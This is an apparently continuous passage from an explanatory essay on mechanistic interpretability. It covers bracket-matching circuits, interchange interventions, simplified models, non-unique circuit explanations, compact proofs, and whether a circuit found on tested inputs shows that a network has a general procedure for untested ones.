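Because the contributions add up, many weak errors can outweigh one reliable component. Suppose a line needs four brackets, and a reliable head adds 2 points to the right token. Ten other components each add 0.3 points to the token for three brackets, which wins by 3 points to 2. Multiplying the head's output by 1.6 strengthens its existing contribution to the right token, which then wins by 3.2 points to 3.

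Rai and colleagues did much the same in real models, ranking heads by reliability and multiplying the output of the best ones by between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to around 100% on lines that needed three or four brackets. Strengthening up to 60 heads had the same effect in every model, except for GPT-2 Small on lines that needed four brackets.

The researchers strengthened the same heads regardless of how many brackets a line needed, and the models stayed almost perfect on lines that needed one or two. So the change can't simply have biased the models toward longer tokens. Strengthening 20 heads also did little harm on a general programming test, where scores went from 30.5% to 29.9% in CodeLlama, from 11.6% to 17.1% in Llama2-7b and from 10.4% to 11.0% in Pythia-6.9B.

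A small change in the model's token probabilities could have produced the jump from 0% to 100%. Within each group of lines, the prompts differed only in a three-digit number, so if the model gave the wrong token a slightly higher probability than the right one on one line, it probably did so on all of them. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial data may exaggerate the benefit. On arithmetic, where the prompts vary more, the same technique improved Llama3-8B's addition only from 82% to 84%, though it raised Pythia's multiplication from 14% to 35%.

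A model may also have more than one way to get the right answer. In Pythia, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to around 100%. But strengthening a head that matters for a task doesn't always help. GPT-2 Medium reached around 100% with ten strengthened heads, then fell to 4% when the researchers also strengthened five heads that patching had identified as important earlier in the calculation.

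Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models generally work this way, with several mechanisms of uneven reliability contributing to each output. A model can therefore answer badly despite having a sound procedure, or answer well through mechanisms that don't amount to understanding. They would credit a model with understanding when it reliably uses sound circuitry and that circuitry controls the output. By that standard, CodeLlama's best head is not enough, and GPT-2 XL fell short before the researchers intervened, regardless of which answers its heads favoured.

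Strengthening heads also differs from giving someone a pencil and paper, because Rai and colleagues used the right answers to choose the heads, and part of the improvement came from that choice. GPT-2 XL had no head that was accurate for all four numbers of brackets. Its near-perfect performance came from combining partly reliable heads, which is closer to a better-balanced bag of heuristics than to a hidden general procedure.

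Even CodeLlama's best head may follow a bounded rule. It attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open, but in these prompts no bracket closes before the end, so the number of open brackets always rises with the length of the line. The head could be using either. A line such as "print(str(len(str(61)) + 7" has four opening brackets but needs only two more closing ones. If the head still favoured the right token on many lines like this, it would be tracking which brackets are open. Lines that need five or more closing brackets would test whether it can do this beyond the four cases that have their own token.

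## What a circuit shows about inputs nobody tested

CodeLlama's best head might track open brackets or only line length. Any circuit that researchers find by studying a fixed set of inputs leaves a similar question open. To conclude that the network has a general procedure, they have to show that the circuit carries out the procedure's steps and that those steps would still give right answers on other inputs.

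### Swapping part of a sum

Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c, and someone proposes that it first works out S = a + b and then S + c. The proposed algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if something inside the network corresponds to S, and changing it changes the network's output exactly as changing S changes the algorithm's output. A researcher can test this in five steps:

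1. Choose a layer, and a *map* that rewrites the layer's values in new coordinates. Label some of those coordinates S.
2. Run the network on a base input, say 1 + 2 + 3, and on a source input, say 5 + 7 + 9.
3. Replace the S coordinates of the base run with those of the source run, and convert the result back into ordinary internal values.
4. Let the rest of the network finish the base run from there.
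5. Compare the output with the algorithm's. With S = 12 from the source and c = 3 from the base, the algorithm gives 15.

Ordinary activation patching shows only that the output depends on a value. Here the output also has to change to a particular number, and rival proposals predict different numbers:

| What the swapped coordinates hold | Calculation after the swap | Predicted output |
| --- | --- | --- |
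| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |
| a | 5 + 2 + 3 | 10 |
| a + b | 12 + 3 | 15 |
| a + c | 14 + 2 | 16 |
| b + c | 1 + 16 | 17 |
| The whole total | 21 | 21 |

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to find a map. A computer gradually adjusts the map until the swaps give the predicted outputs, and researchers then score it on new pairs of inputs.

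### Perfect swaps within a range

Suppose the network passes every swap for the digits 0 to 9. S then runs from 0 to 18 and c from 0 to 9, which makes 190 combinations. All of them also occur without swapping. For example, putting S = 12 into a run with c = 3 produces the same combination as 5 + 7 + 3. The swaps are therefore good evidence that the network computes a + b as an intermediate step, but it could still use a table with 190 entries for the second step. The stored value of S could also be capped at 18, so that the network computes a function like "quus", which agrees with addition on every tested sum. In either case, the network could not work out 14 + 9 + 3.

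Swaps can reach further if researchers leave gaps in the inputs. Say they train and test the network only on sums up to 15. They can take S = 14 from 7 + 7 + 1 and put it into 0 + 1 + 9. Both inputs are familiar, but the network has never had to combine 14 with 9. If it answers 23, that is much better evidence that the second step adds. (This only works if the network has an output for 23, which it may lack if training never required one.)

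High faithfulness has the same weakness, and selecting the inputs can make it worse. The study of Llama3-8B's heuristics measured faithfulness only on correctly answered prompts, which is sensible when the aim is to find the parts that produce right answers. But suppose researchers test the four-state bracket device on strings up to depth 5 and keep only the strings it judges correctly. An exact count then explains the verdicts as well as the four-state rule does, because the researchers have discarded every tested string on which the two differ.

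### Simplified networks that generalise differently

Researchers often simplify an attention head to understand it, for instance by plotting its values in two or three dimensions. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified network still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and scored them on closing brackets at least ten positions away from the brackets they matched. The networks were perfect on strings that repeated a training pattern of opening and closing with different bracket types, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than in training. Their internal workings resembled Yao and colleagues' two-layer design, which uses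 nesting depth to find the most recent bracket still open.

A head sets its attention by comparing a list of numbers at the current position, the *query*, with a list at each position it can attend to, the *key*. Friedman and colleagues kept only the strongest few dimensions of the second layer's queries and keys. With four dimensions, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions often differed from the original's, which were still correct. With eight dimensions, it did badly on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have concluded that the network had learned a narrower rule than it had.

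The strongest dimensions encoded coarse information, such as whether a depth was odd or even. That information seems to have been nearly enough for the familiar strings, but the new strings depended on weaker dimensions that the simplification had removed.

Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. The researchers made the head put all its attention on the best-matching bracket instead of spreading some over the others. This hardly changed the network's behaviour except on the deeper strings, where the simplified network did slightly better than the original. So in some of its errors, the original had found the right bracket but attended too much to others, which is more like a lack of precision than a missing rule. But the improvement was small, and in many of the remaining errors the head attended to a bracket at the wrong depth.

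The gap also appeared in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified and original networks agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. For one head, agreement on names that had appeared earlier in the code fell from 75% on Java to as low as 61% on another language. But Friedman and colleagues found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

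Fitting the simplification to unfamiliar inputs as well might reduce the problem, but researchers would need to know which ones to include. Even then, the simplification could omit a feature that matters only on rare inputs because the feature is too weak.

### Attention patterns that mislead

Friedman's networks looked fairly tidy inside, which may be unusual. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings shorter than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket nested up to four deep. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. The obvious method is for the second layer to attend to the last open bracket, but most of the networks had other attention patterns. Between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the patterns differed almost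 as much as random ones do, by an average of about 2.2 on the researchers' measure, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

Wen and colleagues also proved that a head can attend equally to every position and still support perfect predictions on strings of any length. A matched pair of brackets should have no effect on which closing bracket comes next. If the opening bracket contributes v to the average and the closing bracket contributes −v, the pair cancels out. This leaves only the unclosed brackets, and the MLP after the head can pick out the deepest one. Someone who looked only at the attention pattern would wrongly conclude that the head ignores the structure of the string.

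Weights can mislead in the same way. Deleting weights from a large enough random transformer can produce close imitations of two quite different transformers, with one chosen weight matrix identical in both imitations. That matrix alone can't show which of the two functions the network computes.

These results count against methods that examine one part at a time. Wen and colleagues say the results don't contradict work on whole circuits. Another of their experiments shows that a measurement inside a network can help predict its behavior on longer inputs. For networks whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, they proved that perfect predictions at every length require the two brackets in each matched pair to cancel out. From this proof they knew to measure how far trained networks fell short of cancellation, and they then tested the networks on strings of 400 to 500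 brackets. Networks with worse cancellation generally did worse on these strings, and training that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy.

### Many explanations for one small network

Even an exhaustive search of a whole network may produce more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. One of several ways to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "a without b" and "b without a", and then see whether either is true.

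The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit, and 85 gave all the right answers on their own. A neuron in a circuit could often stand for several logical steps, so each circuit could be labeled consistently in about 536 ways on average. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that passed every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

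Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

Many of these explanations differ only about where in the network a step happens, which matters little for whether the network has a general procedure. "Exclusive or" also has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so explanations that get all four right give the same answers. The problem becomes serious when a task has unlimited inputs and two explanations fit every tested input but predict different answers on untested ones.

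Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the network. This seems right if the predictions extend to the inputs in question. Otherwise researchers still have to choose between the explanations, most directly by running the network on an input for which the explanations predict different outputs. Preferring the smallest circuit is a weaker reply, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different account. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to include a reason for each part it leaves out.

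### When the map does the calculation

Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers may use any map in the swapping test, every algorithm for a task passes perfectly on every network that solves the task, so passing doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The proof's main assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same internal values at any layer, that each layer can still lead to every possible output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables.

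In the three-digit sum, suppose the network computes a + b first, but someone wants to show that it computes b + c. If the layer's values differ for every input, a complicated enough map can recover a, b and c from them, add b and c, and write the result in a coordinate. After the swap, the reverse map can produce internal values that make the rest of the network give the output the b + c proposal predicts. Every swap then succeeds, even though the map computed b + c rather than the network.

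The researchers also tried this on language models, using the task of finishing sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to". The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. With a complicated map, Pythia models with random weights passed 100% of the swaps, although they could not do the task. Some partly trained models also passed 100%, long before they learned the task.

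The usual reply is to allow only *linear* maps, which in this study rotate or reflect the layer's values without distorting them. This restriction makes the test informative again. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and their scores rose roughly along with the model's accuracy. But a linear map can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

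Testing the same type of map on an untrained network partly solves this problem. If the map also scores 100% on a network with random weights, its score on the trained network is no evidence about what training produced. Researchers can also give several rival algorithms the same type of map and compare their scores, as in the study of shuffled objects that tested four methods by their predicted signatures. In practice, even complicated maps didn't fit every algorithm. One that copied the first of four inputs scored about 50% on an equality task, whichever map the researchers used. The researchers attribute this to the limited size of their maps, so a larger map might have fit this algorithm too.

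The theorem also doesn't establish whether a map that researchers fit to some inputs will work on others, since the proof uses complete information about the network. The maps for Pythia worked on new sentences, but these were of the same type as the sentences used for fitting. A more useful test for a general procedure would be to fit the map on brackets nested up to 3 deep, leave it unchanged, and then do swaps on brackets nested 6 deep. A map that only encoded the answers at shallow depths would probably fail.

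### Explanations that yield a proof

An explanation of how a network works can also reduce the computation needed to prove that the network is accurate. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model's single attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

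There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by running the network on every one. A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the network works to avoid checking most of them. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst case. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the proof is still valid, but the accuracy it guarantees is lower. The table gives averages for the 151 networks.

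| Method of proof | Computer operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every list | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyse the network's main paths separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention and copying | about 2 million | 70.2% |

These guarantees cover every list of four numbers in the range, including lists that nobody tested. Shorter proofs give lower guarantees, in large part because of small leftover terms with no obvious pattern. Without information about how these terms combine, the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all push towards the wrong answer. Gross and colleagues expect such errors to be a key obstacle, since they can add up quickly as a network gets more components.

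The proofs don't cover lists of five numbers, but the explanation suggests what would happen with them. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In the list 14, 14, 14, 15, the three 14s together get 3 units and the 15 gets 3.4, so the weights narrowly favour 15. With a fourth 14, the 14s would get 4 units, and the same weights would favour 14. Someone would have to add a fifth position to the network to run this list, but position hardly affects its attention. If this is right, the network has a bounded heuristic that happens to be nearly exact for lists of four, and a researcher could learn this without running a longer list. A larger ratio would fix this list, but a long enough run of 14s would still outweigh a single 15.

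### From one set of inputs to another

Sometimes a network handles new inputs correctly but the circuit that researchers found doesn't. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared circuits for versions of the same task that differed in, for instance, wording or the number of people in a sentence. They used GPT-2 Small, a Qwen model and a Llama model. Each circuit worked on the other version's inputs in only 43 of 136 pairs of versions. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did.

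One task was to read which object is in which box and then say what a particular box contains. In the Qwen model, a circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A researcher who tested only questions about the first object would have found a faithful circuit that poorly explains how the model does the task as a whole.

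The researchers also showed that a faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. In the Llama model, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, which is worse than no circuit, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found using an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and almost all of its connections came from the two separate circuits. A network that used one method for short inputs and another for long ones could likewise have a single circuit with high faithfulness on both lengths.

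But different circuits don't always mean different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. The study extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common tokens in some prompts and rare ones in others. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But the circuits mostly worked on one another's inputs, and in all but the smallest model, a core that most of them shared gave at least 99% of their performance. Repeating the search with the same kind of tokens also produced different circuits.

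Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The tests found two mechanisms in these models. On the copying task, the tests could still have missed very small differences, or differences between positions in the text. Makou and colleagues' conclusion fits the results of Rai and colleagues, who compared nine pairs of circuits for continuing repeated sequences and found that, in every pair, each circuit worked on the other's inputs. Testing circuits on each other's inputs, as both studies do, seems much more reliable than comparing their diagrams.

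A circuit consists of specific connections between components, but many researchers score it with every outgoing connection of those components included. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### From one model to another

A claim like "transformers add numbers on circles" goes beyond the networks anyone has studied. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways such a claim might hold for another model. The other model's components might do the same job, occupy a similar place, develop at a similar stage of training, connect to other components in the same way, or have weights with a similar geometry.

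Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine random starts for each. The heads appeared at about the same time in all the models, after roughly two billion tokens of training, but their positions in the network varied more. This gives some support to general claims about when such heads develop, though an attention pattern alone doesn't establish a head's function. More complicated methods may be less consistent across models. The GPT-2 models, for example, learned two different ways of tracking shuffled objects.

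*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether two models work in the same way without first explaining either. Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task. They then check whether a model's internal values are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. They measure similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one set of values into the other. The score is 0 if each model always resembles its own variants more, and 1 if it does so only half the time, because the comparison then can't tell the two models apart.

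They first tried this on six hand-built methods for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted. With 100 variants of each method, pairs of models that used the same method got high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, scores were much higher within the GPT-2 and Pythia families (0.73 and 0.92) than between them (0.13), which agrees with earlier circuit studies.

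If this works more widely, researchers could examine a small model and apply the explanation to a large one. But the score depends on the inputs they choose. A bracket counter that can track 3 levels of nesting and one that can track 300 can have identical internal values on every string up to depth 3, so they would count as equivalent unless the test strings went deeper. Sun and Toneva note that a match between an algorithm and a network is necessary but not sufficient for the network to be running that algorithm.

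### Robust success and understanding

Some philosophers infer mechanism more directly from behaviour. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, discusses the argument that heuristics can't explain *robust* success, meaning success that would continue if circumstances were somewhat different. In Yetman's example, Maha has to drive to her children's school from a new starting point. She might use a map, try every road, or follow a rule like "take every right turn" that happens to lead to the school from anywhere in the city. The right-turn rule fails if a road is closed or she is in another city. So if she would still have reached the school in those cases, the rule can't explain her success.

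Yetman raises the objection that robustness depends on the task and the surroundings. The right-turn rule works from every starting point in one city, so it does explain robust success there. Similarly, the four-state bracket device would have been right on any string up to depth 3, including strings nobody gave it. The argument therefore works only against a particular heuristic, and only if the network succeeds where that heuristic would fail. Trying every road also complicates the argument, because it is a general procedure (given enough time and petrol) that doesn't need a map. A network could likewise have a general procedure without the kind of internal representation Yetman wants to find.

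Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three tiers instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. In *conceptual understanding*, a model has one internal feature that connects many descriptions of the same thing. A sceptic may object that any good predictor of text will contain values that correlate with things in the world, without those values being about anything. Beckmann and Queloz reply with an experiment in which researchers amplified Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature affects the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use, because the researchers had set it to ten times its normal maximum.

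In *state-of-the-world understanding*, a model connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. OthelloGPT's record of the board may not be a good example, because the local rules that help update it sometimes go wrong, so the record may be unreliable in unusual positions.

*Principled understanding* is the tier that comes closest to having a general procedure. A model reaches it when it stops relying on memorised facts and learns a compact circuit that connects them, as the modular addition network did. Compactness is good evidence against a stored table, but it doesn't rule out a bounded rule, since the four-state device is compact too. Beckmann and Queloz also accept that heuristics survive alongside the higher tiers, and on an unfamiliar input those heuristics could outweigh even a fully general circuit.
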